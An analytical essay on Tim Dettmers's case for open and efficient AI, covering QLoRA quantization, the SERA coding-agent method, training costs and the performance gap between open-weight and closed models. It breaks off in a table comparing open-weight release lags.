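# Tim Dettmers's Case for Open and Efficient AI

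## Who Tim Dettmers is and what he argues

Tim Dettmers is a machine-learning researcher who develops ways to run and adapt large AI models on cheap hardware. He is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. Programmers know him mainly for bitsandbytes, a free software library that reduces the memory a model needs. *Tim Dettmers*, a profile by the funder Schmidt Sciences, reports that the library is growing by 2.2 million installations a month. His 2024 doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, *Accessible Foundation Models*, is about running, adapting and training large general-purpose models on less equipment than companies use. In August 2024 he shifted his research to coding agents, which are models that use tools to work through a software task in many steps. He describes this change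 in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026).

Alongside his technical work, Dettmers has argued in talks, interviews and blog posts since 2023 about who gets to work with capable AI. His view is roughly that it need not be limited to a handful of companies, because students and small laboratories can do serious work by applying efficient methods to openly released models. He has much more evidence for some parts of this case than for others, and one part, that scarce computing makes for better research, does not fit easily with the rest.

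### What it takes to run a model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It stores what it learned in training in its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them. Inference is running the trained model to get output, and fine-tuning is training it further on new data to change its behavior. Both normally happen on GPUs, processors that were first made for game graphics but also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. A GPU needs the weights in its own memory to work at full speed.

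That requirement is where the cost comes in. Take a model with 65 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, which is 2 bytes:

65 billion × 2 bytes = 130 GB

A high-end gaming GPU of 2023 held 24 GB, so the weights alone would need six such cards. Ordinary fine-tuning takes several times more memory, because for each weight it adjusts, the computer must also store a gradient (the size and direction of the next correction) and, with the usual training algorithms, running averages of earlier gradients.

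Quantization, the technique Dettmers is best known for, reduces the "2 bytes" in that sum by storing each weight in fewer bits. He went through the numbers in an August 2023 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold, recorded days after Meta released its Llama 2 models. The largest of them has 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits, Dettmers said, it needs five consumer GPUs (strictly six, since the weights take up 140 GB, more than five cards hold), while a home machine normally takes two or three and at most four. At 4 bits the weights shrink to 35 GB and fit on two cards, in a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. The 4-bit version also produces about eight words a second instead of two, because with a single user the speed depends mostly on how much memory the GPU must read for each word.

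The numbers have changed a lot since then. In *dlab Open Source Week*, a 21 September post announcing software from his university group, Dettmers (2026) reports what he calls high-quality output from a 35-billion-parameter model at 1.5 bits per weight. He also says the group's software runs a 125-billion-parameter model on one 24 GB card. If that model is also stored at 1.5 bits per weight, its weights take up about 23.4 GB, leaving almost no memory free.

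All of this helps only people who can get the weights. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, and outsiders send queries through its product or paid programming interface (API). In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone may download and run, from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code so that others can replicate them. Open-source models are rare. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

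Dettmers uses these terms more loosely. He called Llama 2 "open source" in 2023, though it is an open-weight model, and he still often uses the term for both. The difference hardly matters for most of his arguments, since a person can run, compress and fine-tune a model with the weights alone. It matters more when he talks about science, because finding out why a model behaves as it does may require knowing what went into it.

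### Who gets to work with the models

Dettmers (2024) states the problem most plainly in the abstract of *Accessible Foundation Models*, a talk at the University of Maryland on 11 April 2024. He wrote that as models grow, working with them takes more computing, "blocking almost everyone from studying, adapting, or otherwise using these models" except by sending queries to an API. He closed with plans to make them 100 times more accessible, but did not specify whether he meant cost, memory or the number of people able to use them. His thesis abstract repeats the argument nearly word for word but omits the figure.

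Someone with only an API can see what a model produces but cannot inspect or alter its weights, the numbers that produce the output. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) identified more than 250 publications that used open language models in ways that require the weights. This is good outside support for the value of access, but weaker support for the claim about "almost everyone", because a count of published papers includes only researchers who had access, and Dettmers does not estimate how many did not.

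In November 2024, in Interconnects' *Interviewing Tim Dettmers on open-source AI*, Dettmers told academics with few GPUs not to pre-train language models. Pre-training is the long first stage of training that gives a model its general abilities. He gave this advice even though his thesis includes a method for training large models from scratch over ordinary internet connections. He wants these academics to have access to models that others have paid to build.

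Another of his reasons for supporting access comes from his own life, which he described on Manifold. He grew up in a German village with dyslexia that his teachers did not recognise, and left school without a diploma. German universities would not admit him, so he took a programming apprenticeship and a distance-learning degree. He learned machine learning through Kaggle, a website that runs data-science competitions, where he could try out neural-network software he had written himself. He said that he would not be where he is without the internet, and that "language models can give something similar to people." He wants people to be able to fine-tune models and build with them, so that they have the skills to take part at the highest level as the economy changes.

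Dettmers's story is weak evidence for a claim about the economy, because it is only one case and he is unusually gifted at the subject. But it shows what kind of access he means. The internet gave him material to read and a place to practise without anyone's permission, and he thinks of a downloadable model on a home computer in the same way. At the end of the interview, he put the price at $4,000 for a machine that lasts for years, or about $100 of rented computing for an interesting experiment.

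His later writing complicates this. In a blog post of 13 January 2026, *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?*, Dettmers called using agents an "essential skill" without which people will struggle to find a good job. He had built his own skill over eight months, mainly with Claude Code, a closed product from Anthropic. So a person can evidently learn to use AI well without access to a model's weights. The argument from skills therefore supports cheap access to good models of any kind, and open models in particular only for people who want to learn how to change them.

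Dettmers's third argument is that people can adapt language models for themselves. In *Making language models accessible to all*, published on 2 January, University of Washington writer Lobos (2024) quotes him as saying that people can work with the largest available models on a home computer, without servers costing $50,000 or more. He adds that they can fine-tune a model on their personal data: "You can take it and make it your own."

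Companies that sell closed models also offer fine-tuning, and Nathan Lambert, who wrote the Harvard lecture and was then a colleague at Ai2, pressed Dettmers on this in the Interconnects interview. Dettmers answered that customers must upload their data, which raises privacy problems, and that they cannot tell what the service does or whether the company has changed it. He also said that people who run the process themselves learn to recognise a failing run and can pass that knowledge on. By 2026 he was applying the argument to businesses, which he says can train an open model on private code without showing it to an outside provider. This is the purpose of SERA, his group's coding agent. This part of his case depends most directly on open weights, because users of a closed model, even a free one, do not have a copy they can alter and keep.

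### Working with less

Dettmers also believes that a shortage of computing can improve research. As evidence, he returns to his doctoral years. He told Interconnects that he worked part-time at Meta for about two years and could run experiments on roughly 500 GPUs. He took on problems that needed a lot of computing and did not get far. Back at the University of Washington he had much less, had to think harder about which problems were worth the computing, and made "much more progress".

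His rule from this lesson was to find an informative baseline experiment that runs in four GPU-hours, which is four hours on one GPU or one hour on four. He said results at that size often don't carry over exactly to larger models but do correlate with results there. An idea that fails the small test is almost certainly wrong, and one that passes might be right and deserves a bigger test. With such a test, he would run a hundred experiments at a time, then another hundred, and quickly discard bad ideas.

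The rule is sensible, but it requires more equipment than the word "scarce" suggests. A hundred runs of four GPU-hours each take four hours on 100 GPUs and nearly seventeen days on one. Dettmers was closer to the first situation, since the university had around 600 GPUs and he could use 100 or 200 of them most of the time through a queue for idle machines. When he looked for a faculty job, he found that very few institutions had good GPU systems. In the Lobos profile, he said that home computers are enough for using large models, but he also credited the university's supercomputer with keeping his research at the cutting edge.

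Something he said later in the Interconnects interview reveals another weakness in the comparison. At Meta he was trying to find new network designs, and all those projects failed because nothing beat the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use. So the two periods differed in subject as well as in hardware. Abundant hardware may have led him to choose badly, as he believes, or he may have picked a problem on which almost everybody was failing, and which he would have failed to solve with 50 GPUs too.

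He has nonetheless put the point more strongly over time. In *The best model for your team?*, an April 2026 episode of the podcast Dev Interrupted, he retold the story and concluded only that more resources do not necessarily mean better results. By September he was predicting in *dlab Open Source Week* that the most exciting work of the next decade will come from university labs, "not in spite of their limited resources, but because of them." As newer evidence, the post describes how he asked his group's research agent, running locally, to find a fresh problem in bioinformatics, a field he says he knows little about. The problem had to allow fast progress and tests light enough to run on the machines at hand. In about two hours the agent produced four results, including the discovery of flaws in the field's evaluation data, though it did not match the best existing methods on the problem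 as a whole. That is impressive for one machine, but it is a single run on a problem chosen to suit the hardware, and it does not show how a decade's work would divide between universities and companies that can run the same kind of agent thousands of times.

This is compatible with the complaint that scale shuts people out if researchers need a minimum amount of hardware to run an experiment at all, and extra GPUs beyond that add less than careful thought does. Dettmers has not set it out in those terms, but he comes close in his January 2026 account of building SERA, which his team began with 32 GPUs. He wrote that "you need resources to learn to be resourceful," and that at the start "you do not have them yet." On this reading, his efficiency methods matter because they lower the minimum. They are no reason to think that researchers who have less than the minimum are better off that way.

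### The best AI for anyone

In the same post, dated 27 January 2026, Dettmers gave the broadest statement of his main research goal, which "remains to make the best AI available and accessible to anyone." He wrote "remains" because he had just described giving up the work that made him known. A Stanford seminar notice from October 2023, Arora (2023), in *MLSys Seminar Episode 82*, gave his primary goal as democratizing large models by making them more efficient, with quantization first among the methods. Within a year he had decided that efficiency research was running into diminishing returns and that chatbots would not raise productivity enough, so he switched to agents. He later returned to efficiency work. Cohere Labs' *Frontier Local AI* (2026), the announcement of a talk he gave on 8 September, describes combining compression with agent software to let people run agents of 300 billion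 parameters on personal hardware, which he expects to become more attractive as AI gets more expensive.

Compression can put the best downloadable model on a home computer, but outsiders can't compress a model whose owner keeps the weights private. If "the best AI" is taken literally, the goal requires open models that are about as good as closed ones, and whether open models can be that good is a separate question.

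Dettmers also means more by "accessible" than he did in 2023, when he talked mostly about memory and the price of GPUs. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to generative AI, distinguishes between releasing a system's components and who can get and use them. Dettmers now makes a similar distinction. He writes that people need both resources and expertise, and that hardware solves only the first problem. He does not count software as open source if only experienced researchers can run it. His remedy is to hide every technical detail the user does not have to think about. He says most of his group's effort for the September release went into that, especially into the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and keeps it working for hours without supervision.

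## How his methods cut the cost of adapting a model

Adapting a model costs money because it requires GPUs with enough memory for the training run and because someone has to produce the examples the model learns from. Dettmers first addressed the memory cost with QLoRA, a 2023 method, and later the cost of producing examples with SERA.

### QLoRA

In early 2023, ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of the largest LLaMA model, a 65-billion-parameter predecessor of Llama 2, took more than 780 GB of GPU memory, or 12 bytes per weight. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) reduced this to less than 48 GB, which fits on one professional GPU. Earlier quantization methods worked for running a model but failed during training.

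Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a short list. Four bits can label sixteen values, and the simplest scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7. For example, a block might contain the weights 0.03, −0.06, 0.10 and −0.08. The computer divides 7 by the largest absolute value, 0.10, to get a scale of 70. It multiplies each weight by 70 and rounds, which gives 2, −4, 7 and −6. Dividing these integers by 70 gives 0.029, −0.057, 0.100 and −0.086. Each weight is at most slightly off, and the computer has to store only the four small integers and the scale.

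Adding a fifth weight of 2.0 lowers the scale to 3.5, and the other four weights all round to zero. QLoRA limits this error by dividing the weights into blocks of 64, each with its own scale, so that an outlier affects only the weights in its block.

Dettmers had already dealt with outliers in LLM.int8(), his 2022 method for running models in 8 bits, which does the few parts of the calculation they affect in 16 bits and the rest in 8. In a separate project on "k-bit inference scaling laws", he and Luke Zettlemoyer found that, for a fixed amount of memory, a bigger model at 4 bits generally performs better than a smaller one at higher precision. A 4-bit model is still somewhat worse than the same model at 16 bits, and QLoRA was partly an attempt to recover that loss through fine-tuning.

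It does so without touching the 4-bit weights. Training makes many tiny corrections, and a list of sixteen values is too coarse to record them. QLoRA therefore freezes the quantized weights and trains a small set of extra numbers beside them, an idea it takes from an earlier method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The output of a layer becomes

Y = XW + sXL₁L₂

where X is the layer's input, W its frozen weights and s a fixed scaling number. L₁ and L₂ are the adapters, two thin matrices that hold the only numbers training changes. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With an inner dimension of 64, which the team used for its chatbots, L₁ is 4,096 × 64 and L₂ is 64 × 4,096. Together they contain about 524,000 numbers, or 3% of W. At each step the GPU converts the layer's 4-bit weights back to 16 bits, multiplies, and passes the error signal through them to the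 adapters. It needs gradients and running averages only for the adapters, which removes most of the 780 GB. Dettmers and colleagues found that they had to put adapters on every linear layer to match full fine-tuning, while the inner dimension hardly mattered.

The team also designed a better list of sixteen values, called the 4-bit NormalFloat format (NF4). Trained weights cluster around zero in roughly a bell curve, so evenly spaced values would put too many far from zero, where there are few weights. NF4 spaces its values so that each one should represent an equal share of the weights. Near zero, neighbouring values are about 0.08 apart, while the two highest are 0.72 and 1.0.

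The scales take up room too. One 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight. Double quantization compresses the scales themselves to 8 bits, in blocks of 256 that each have one 32-bit scale:

8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) ≈ 0.127 bits per weight

On a 65-billion-parameter model this saves about 3 GB, which can be enough to make the model fit on a GPU. Finally, paged optimizers handle short spikes in memory use. When a long text would overflow the GPU, the software moves the optimizer's running averages into the computer's ordinary memory and fetches them back when needed. The team saw no slowdown in the 65-billion-parameter runs it timed, but did not determine when one would occur.

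The compression reduces accuracy little, if at all. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, models fine-tuned with adapters averaged 53.1% with 4-bit weights and 53.0% with 16-bit weights. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that QLoRA preserves the performance of full 16-bit fine-tuning. But the team compared it with full fine-tuning only on smaller models, and the paper's limitations section states that the claim remains unproven at 33 and 65 billion parameters, the sizes for which people most needed the method.

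The main demonstration was Guanaco, a family of chatbots that the team made by fine-tuning LLaMA on 9,209 examples from a crowd-sourced set of conversations. The largest took 24 hours to train on one GPU and reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on the Vicuna benchmark, in which GPT-4 judged responses to 80 prompts. A 33-billion-parameter version reached 97.8% after less than 12 hours of training on a consumer GPU.

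These numbers look better than they are, and the paper is frank about it. The 99.3% has a margin of error of 4.4 points. GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first, so the same Guanaco model got 96.7% in one order and 101.9% in the other. GPT-4 also rated its own answers far higher than people did. Human raters agreed with one another only moderately, and they placed the smallest Guanaco third among eight systems where GPT-4 placed it last. On a larger set of 953 prompts, ChatGPT came out slightly ahead. Guanaco also called 1833 a prime number. (It is 3 × 13 × 47, and the paper's own correction is wrong as well.)

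On MMLU, the largest Guanaco scored 62.2%, slightly below the 63.4% that LLaMA scored without fine-tuning. So a day of training made the model answer like a chatbot but probably added no knowledge. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that the chatbot benchmarks of the time were not trustworthy. The memory saving is the more important result, and it does not depend on a judge's ratings of chatbot answers.

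Dettmers built QLoRA into his bitsandbytes library, and he told Interconnects in 2024 that many companies used it because it was cheap. QLoRA can also save memory after training, because the computer can wait to convert each set of weights back to high precision until it needs them. The 33-billion-parameter Guanaco takes up 21 GB. The conversion is extra work, however, and *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that because of it QLoRA brings no benefit once training is over, which is too strong as far as memory goes.

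Dettmers moved away from quantization because he thought its returns were diminishing, and arithmetic supports that view. Going from 16 bits to 4 on a 65-billion-parameter model frees 97.5 GB of memory, while going from 4 to 2 frees only another 16 GB and carries a greater risk of errors. Researchers have nevertheless continued to work on quantization. In *CLoQ*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) choose better starting values for the adapters and report their clearest gains at 2 bits.

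In the April 2026 podcast, Dettmers extended the point to efficiency work on single GPUs in general. He argued that running a model consists mostly of fetching weights from memory and multiplying, and that chips already do both about as well as physics allows, so engineers now look for gains across whole racks of machines. His own group's 1.5-bit result five months later suggests that models could be compressed further than he thought, even if each further step is harder and saves less.

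### Repairing a small agent

Dettmers began his work on coding agents in 2024 with an 8-billion-parameter model that solved roughly 0% of SWE-bench, while closed models solved around 30%. Each problem in this benchmark is a real bug report from a public Python project. The model must write a patch (a set of line changes) that makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others.

Dettmers studied step-by-step records of frontier models at work, then looked at where the small model went wrong. Its main problem was copying names exactly. An agent must give a function's exact name to look it up, but the small model kept getting names slightly wrong, received an error and tried something else. He added a fuzzy search that matched each wrong name to the closest real function, and the score rose to 7%. The model also sometimes left out the closing tag that marks the end of a tool call. Ensuring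 the tag was always there raised the score to 14%. Further fixes to how the model referred to names and symbols raised it to 24%, compared with 25% for OpenAI's GPT-4o with the agent software of the day.

Fixing the model's tool calls raised its score from 0% to 14%, so it was evidently capable of more than its first score suggested. The comparison with GPT-4o is less conclusive because Dettmers gives no error margins for these scores and GPT-4o did not have his repairs, although by his account closed models copied well and would have needed them less.

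### SERA

In 2025, newer open models, particularly Qwen 3, began to make mostly correct tool calls, and training data became the limiting factor. Coding agents learn from trajectories, records of everything an agent did on a task. The usual way to produce them is to break working code on purpose, confirm with the project's tests that it is broken, have a stronger "teacher" model repair it, and run the tests again. This requires a good set of tests and a lot of infrastructure. Dettmers had his 32 GPUs and, for much of the time, only one intern, Ethan Shen.

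They first tried to teach searching and editing separately. Five hundred examples made an 8-billion-parameter model nearly as good as frontier models at finding the right function, but editing needed so many more that the split saved nothing. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, describe what they settled on instead:

1. A program picks a function from a codebase that works and tells the teacher that it has a bug of a certain type. The teacher explores the code and finds something to change anyway, such as a missing edge case, inaccurate documentation or a clumsy structure.
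2. The teacher turns the record of that run into a written issue, like one a programmer would file.
3. The teacher starts again from the original code, with only the issue to go on, and writes a second patch.
4. The program calculates what share of the first patch's lines also appear in the second. If the first patch has ten lines and the second reproduces six of them, the overlap is 0.6, and the run passes a threshold of 0.5.
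5. A smaller "student" model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, trains on the trajectories.

The team drew its list of 51 bug types from studies of common software faults. A codebase with 1,000 functions therefore yields 51,000 different prompts. Dettmers counts these as 51,000 trajectories, but each prompt leads to two runs, so the maximum is closer to 102,000. The team ran short of computing power long before it ran short of data, and trained on 8,000 trajectories for each project it specialized in.

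The line comparison made very little difference. With up to 7,400 examples, students that learned from unfiltered runs did about as well as students that learned only from perfect matches, and the team's best general model used no filter at all. Shen and colleagues think that a student at this stage mainly learns how to turn an instruction into a search and an edit, and that a wrong patch can show this as well as a right one. They suspect that stronger models need correct code, but they could not test this. Deleting the teacher's written reasoning from the training data, however, lowered the score from 41% to 23%. Companies that sell closed models often hide such reasoning, which is one reason the team chose an open-weight teacher, GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Z.ai.

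The best general model, SERA-32B, learned from a larger teacher model, GLM-4.6. With a 32K context, meaning it can take in 32,000 tokens at once, it solves 49.5% ± 1.9 of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. The ± is the standard deviation over three runs. Qwen 3 without the extra training solves 24.4%. Devstral-Small-2, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, scores about the same as SERA-32B at 32K, with 50.0% ± 1.3, but does better at 64K, with 59.1% ± 1.1 against 54.2% ± 1.4.

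Published prices for SERA run from $400 to $12,000, the two figures from Ai2's launch that The Decoder reported. They buy different things.

| Price | What it buys | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | Matching earlier open-source agents | The Decoder |
| $500 | A baseline that beats the best earlier open-source method | Dettmers, blog post |
| $700 | Training one model that competes with others of its size | Dettmers, podcast |
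| $1,300 | Data and training to specialize in one codebase | Shen and colleagues |
| $2,000 | Data and training for a record among fully open models (40 GPU-days) | Shen and colleagues |
| $9,000 | Matching Devstral-Small-2 | Shen and colleagues |
| $12,000 | Matching leading industry models | The Decoder |

Dettmers does not itemize his $500 or his $700. Both figures are most likely based on a cheaper way of running the teacher. Shen and colleagues put the cost of generating one trajectory and training on it at $0.187 with rented GPUs and $0.092 with Z.ai's paid API. At the API price, 8,000 trajectories cost about $730. For $500, one could get about 5,400 trajectories, which by the team's measurements should give a score between 41.8% and 44%, close to the 42.2% of the best earlier open-source agent. The 19 GPU-days that Dettmers quotes for 7,000 trajectories cover only generating them,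 which costs about $910 on rented GPUs. Training adds roughly $390, for a total of about $1,300.

The higher cost estimates are less certain. The paper's predictions for matching Devstral-Small-2 range from $6,000 to $47,000, depending on the teacher and how it runs, but the main curve behind them is based on runs that cost at most $3,000. The table's figures exclude the cost of making Qwen 3 and the GLM models, and the cost of failed experiments.

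Shen and colleagues also calculate that SERA can reach the same score as SWE-smith, an earlier method that checks its data with tests, 57 times more cheaply. Much of that gap comes from a cheaper teacher and a different base model. When they gave both methods the same teacher, base model and number of examples, SERA still had a real advantage, but a far smaller one than the factor of 57 suggests. It scored 30.0% ± 1.4, compared with 25.3% ± 0.6 for SWE-smith.

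### Can the student beat its teacher?

Ai2 (2026) wrote in its newsletter that a smaller open model can "replicate and even exceed" its teacher when it specializes in one codebase. Dettmers calls this "a massive result". The evidence comes from the three largest projects in SWE-bench Verified: Django, a web framework; Sympy, a mathematics library; and Sphinx, a documentation generator. The team trained a separate student model for each project and compared it with GLM-4.5-Air, the teacher that had generated its training data.

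| Project (problems) | Student, 32K | Teacher, 32K | Student, 64K | Teacher, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django (231) | 52.2% ± 1.6 | 51.2% ± 1.8 | 56.6% ± 0.7 | 58.6% ± 1.4 |
| Sympy (75) | 51.1% ± 1.5 | 48.9% ± 3.1 | 48.0% ± 4.6 | 56.0% ± 1.3 |
| Sphinx (44) | 37.1% ± 7.0 | 43.5% ± 0.6 | 35.6% ± 1.3 | 48.9% ± 2.0 |

At 32K the student leads the teacher on two of the three projects, by about two problems on each. Shen and colleagues list the match with the teacher among their low-confidence findings. The lead also depends on filtering, since the student trails the teacher on all three projects without it. The team tried dropping trajectories with long edits, or with long tool outputs as well, and the table reports whichever setting scored best on each project's test problems.

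With a 64K context, the teacher outperforms the student in every comparison. Shen and colleagues attribute this to training the student only at 32K, which is plausible, but a company choosing between the two models would presumably let the teacher use the longer context.

The evidence for specialized data itself is stronger. On Django, training on 8,000 trajectories from the project gave a score of 52.2%, while training on 10,000 from a mixture of other codebases gave 45.6%. The team has high confidence in differences of this kind.

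All three projects are popular public code that Qwen 3 has probably seen in training, as the paper acknowledges. The team had no private codebase with test problems to try the method on. Dettmers argues that the student can outperform the teacher on private code because the teacher has never seen it. That is reasonable, but the student's base model has not seen that code either, and may start from a lower score than it did on Django.

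Even if the student clearly beat this teacher, it would not be at the frontier. Shen and colleagues place GLM-4.5-Air at about the level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so Ai2's phrase "frontier-level performance" is generous. Dettmers is more careful in his post: "A 32 billion model will not give you frontier performance right now." On the podcast in April, he said that models specialized this way were "not quite there yet" and advised companies to build evaluations from their own private code so they can tell when to switch. SERA can train on a codebase that has no tests, but a company will probably have to write some to find out whether the training worked.

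## Whether open models can compete with the leading labs

Dettmers expects open models to overtake closed ones. He told Interconnects in November 2024 that open source would win over time, but did not say when. He has since given several reasons, some of which have held up better than others.

### Why he expects open models to win

In 2024 his main reason was flexibility. Companies told him they wanted to take some of their own data, fine-tune a model quickly, deploy it and compare it with the previous version. Open models let them build this process from separate parts and fit it to the machines they already have. He thought OpenAI had neither the expertise nor a financial reason to work out what each business needs.

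He also argued that useful AI would consist of complicated systems, with several models and processing steps, and that open developers could build these as well as anyone. The abstract of his talk at MIT, *The Promises and Pitfalls of Open-source Agent Systems*, argues that agents built on open models can match agents built on GPT-4o, and that how people use a model therefore matters much more than which model they use.

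That conclusion goes further than the result, because better software might also help a stronger model, and the labs can write it too. Three months before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Dettmers told Interconnects that he did not believe in agents that make and carry out their own plans, and that he preferred pipelines in which people design the steps. By the middle of 2025, Claude Code was his main tool. His own research also weakened the claim, since a better model, Qwen 3, solved much of the problem he had been patching with software.

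His argument from private data is stronger. On the April 2026 podcast, Dettmers called private data the biggest advantage of open models. He said that frontier models do worse on less common material, and that many companies tell him these models do not work for them. A frontier lab will not add one company's unusual code to its training data, but the company can train an open model on it. He wants to extend the method behind SERA from 32 billion parameters to about 350 billion, where he expects specialized models to outperform frontier models. But a closed agent can also read a company's code while it works, if the company allows it, so training on the code has to help more than letting a better model read the same files.

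In December 2025 Dettmers added an economic argument in a post called *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He says American companies believe that whoever has the best model will get almost all the users, while China focuses more on how widely people use AI and subsidises applications to encourage adoption. He argues that firms will adopt a model that is useful at a reasonable cost, and that settling for "good enough" usually brings the largest gain in productivity. He thinks the Chinese approach is wiser, particularly if models no longer improve quickly.

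So far, OpenAI's progress has not slowed on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks and is produced by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's main model gained 3.7 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2, which came out the day after Dettmers's post, and another 4.5 points by GPT-5.5 in April 2026, over about the same length of time. Customers have also paid a great deal for better models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) attributes Anthropic's annualized revenue of more than $65 billion to coding and agent work. Even if customers only need a model that is "good enough", that is a reason to choose a cheap model, which need not be open.

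### Why large models are cheap only with many users

The same December post explains why open models had less impact than people expected. Anyone can download a large model, but running it cheaply takes many GPUs and many users.

A GPU serving one user spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. If it serves a hundred users together, it can fetch each weight once and use it for a hundred tokens, so the cost per token falls sharply.

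A very large model does not fit on one GPU, so the provider splits it across many, which must keep exchanging intermediate results. An efficient system hides the delay by computing on some requests while the results for others travel over the network. It must also divide the key-value cache, the stored intermediate results that let a model continue a long text without processing it all again. Dettmers argues that a deployment needs a certain number of GPUs to do this well, and enough users to keep them busy.

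Suppose an efficient deployment takes 64 GPUs at $2 an hour each, or $128 an hour in total. A provider whose customers use 200 million tokens an hour pays $0.64 per million tokens, while a company whose staff use 2 million tokens an hour pays $64 per million for the same model on the same machines.

Dettmers thinks software can remove this advantage. The two main free programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, are built to copy the labs' large deployments and are less efficient at smaller scales. He argues that better software would let people run a model of about 300 billion parameters as efficiently as OpenAI or Anthropic runs its own. The labs' lead in infrastructure "might vanish overnight", and their expensive hardware would become a liability.

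He does not explain in the post how the software would do this, and a lone user still cannot share each fetch with a hundred others. His own compression work may be part of the answer. At 1.5 bits per weight, a 300-billion-parameter model takes up 56 GB, which fits on three 24 GB gaming cards. The GPUs also fetch less than a tenth as much data as they would at 16 bits. A user who runs many agents at once gets some of the sharing that a provider gets from its customers.

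But the best open models have grown well past that size. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Even at 1.5 bits per weight, it would need 22 such cards. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on one server scored ten points below the top model on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best that runs on one GPU scored twenty-three points below. The best open model was only about three points behind the best closed one. People who want to run a model at home therefore lose far more performance to the limits of their hardware than to choosing open weights.

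Most users avoid the problem by paying a hosting company, which runs one copy of an open model for many customers. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, had open weights. This shows that open models can attract many users without waiting for new software, though not that they lead overall, because OpenRouter's figures leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But customers of a hosting company again send private data to someone else's machines, and a model specialized for one company has only that company's staff to keep the GPUs busy.

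Mozilla's developer survey partly supports Dettmers's diagnosis. Infrastructure cost was the most common complaint about open models, at 27%, while only 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blames on tooling. Developers who had given up on open models complained about cost no more than those who still used them, but they reported more trouble with day-to-day operation.

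Hosted open models may also be losing their price advantage. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) identifies the strongest model at each budget, from 1% to 300% of GPT-5's cost per task. An open model was strongest at 41% of budgets in June and at 3% by the end of October. Village is a software vendor and used its own capability score. Such a large change in four months could also easily reverse. Still, a closed lab can evidently cut prices or release a cheaper model when open models threaten its business.

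### What happened to his 2024 forecasts

Dettmers expected open source to win, but he told Interconnects in the same conversation that "we are at the end of open source models now." He said Meta would probably not release an open Llama 4, except perhaps in small versions, and that there would be no open model at the level of GPT-5, which did not yet exist.

Meta released two Llama 4 models with open weights in April 2025, so Dettmers was wrong about the release. He was closer to right about Meta's direction. Interconnects' *The State of Open Models* (2025) lists "Llama's fade" among that year's main events, and Meta offered its strongest model of April 2026, Muse Spark, only through an API.

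The second forecast took longer to fail. OpenAI released its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, two days before GPT-5, but it scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 in April 2026, a little over eight months after GPT-5 came out. The margins of error overlap, so Kimi K2.6 is better described as matching GPT-5 than as beating it.

Dettmers reconciled his pessimism about releases with his optimism about open source by saying that "we don't need much better models," only better ways to work with them. But SERA depended on models that came out after he said this.

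He was also wrong about reasoning. OpenAI's o1, new at the time, wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. Dettmers called this "a really bad research direction" and advised open developers not to copy it. He argued that reasoning depends on working memory, and that working memory correlates only weakly with intelligence. He gave himself as an example, since his dyslexia puts him in the bottom 5% for working memory with symbols.

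Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, describes it as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Dettmers soon benefited from open reasoning models himself. He cited Qwen 3's better reasoning as a reason open agents had improved, and SERA did much worse when its training data left out its teacher's written reasoning. In December 2025 he wrote that he preferred Kimi K2 Thinking, another open reasoning model, to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 for coding.

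His underlying worry, that o1 looked impressive but had little practical use, was more reasonable. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used R1, an open reasoning model, for economically valuable work. By August 2026, about a year and a half after R1's release, they considered Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow.

### How far behind open models are

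The gap is usually measured by how long ago the best closed model was as good as the best open model is now. Epoch AI did this for every day from January to late May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these, a standard that favors open models. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. On average, the best open and closed models' scores differed by 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

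Epoch thinks even this may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and the closed labs do not always release their best models.

A newer measurement uses another index from Artificial Analysis, which is designed for comparisons over time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how far several open models trailed on the day their weights became public:

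| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 |
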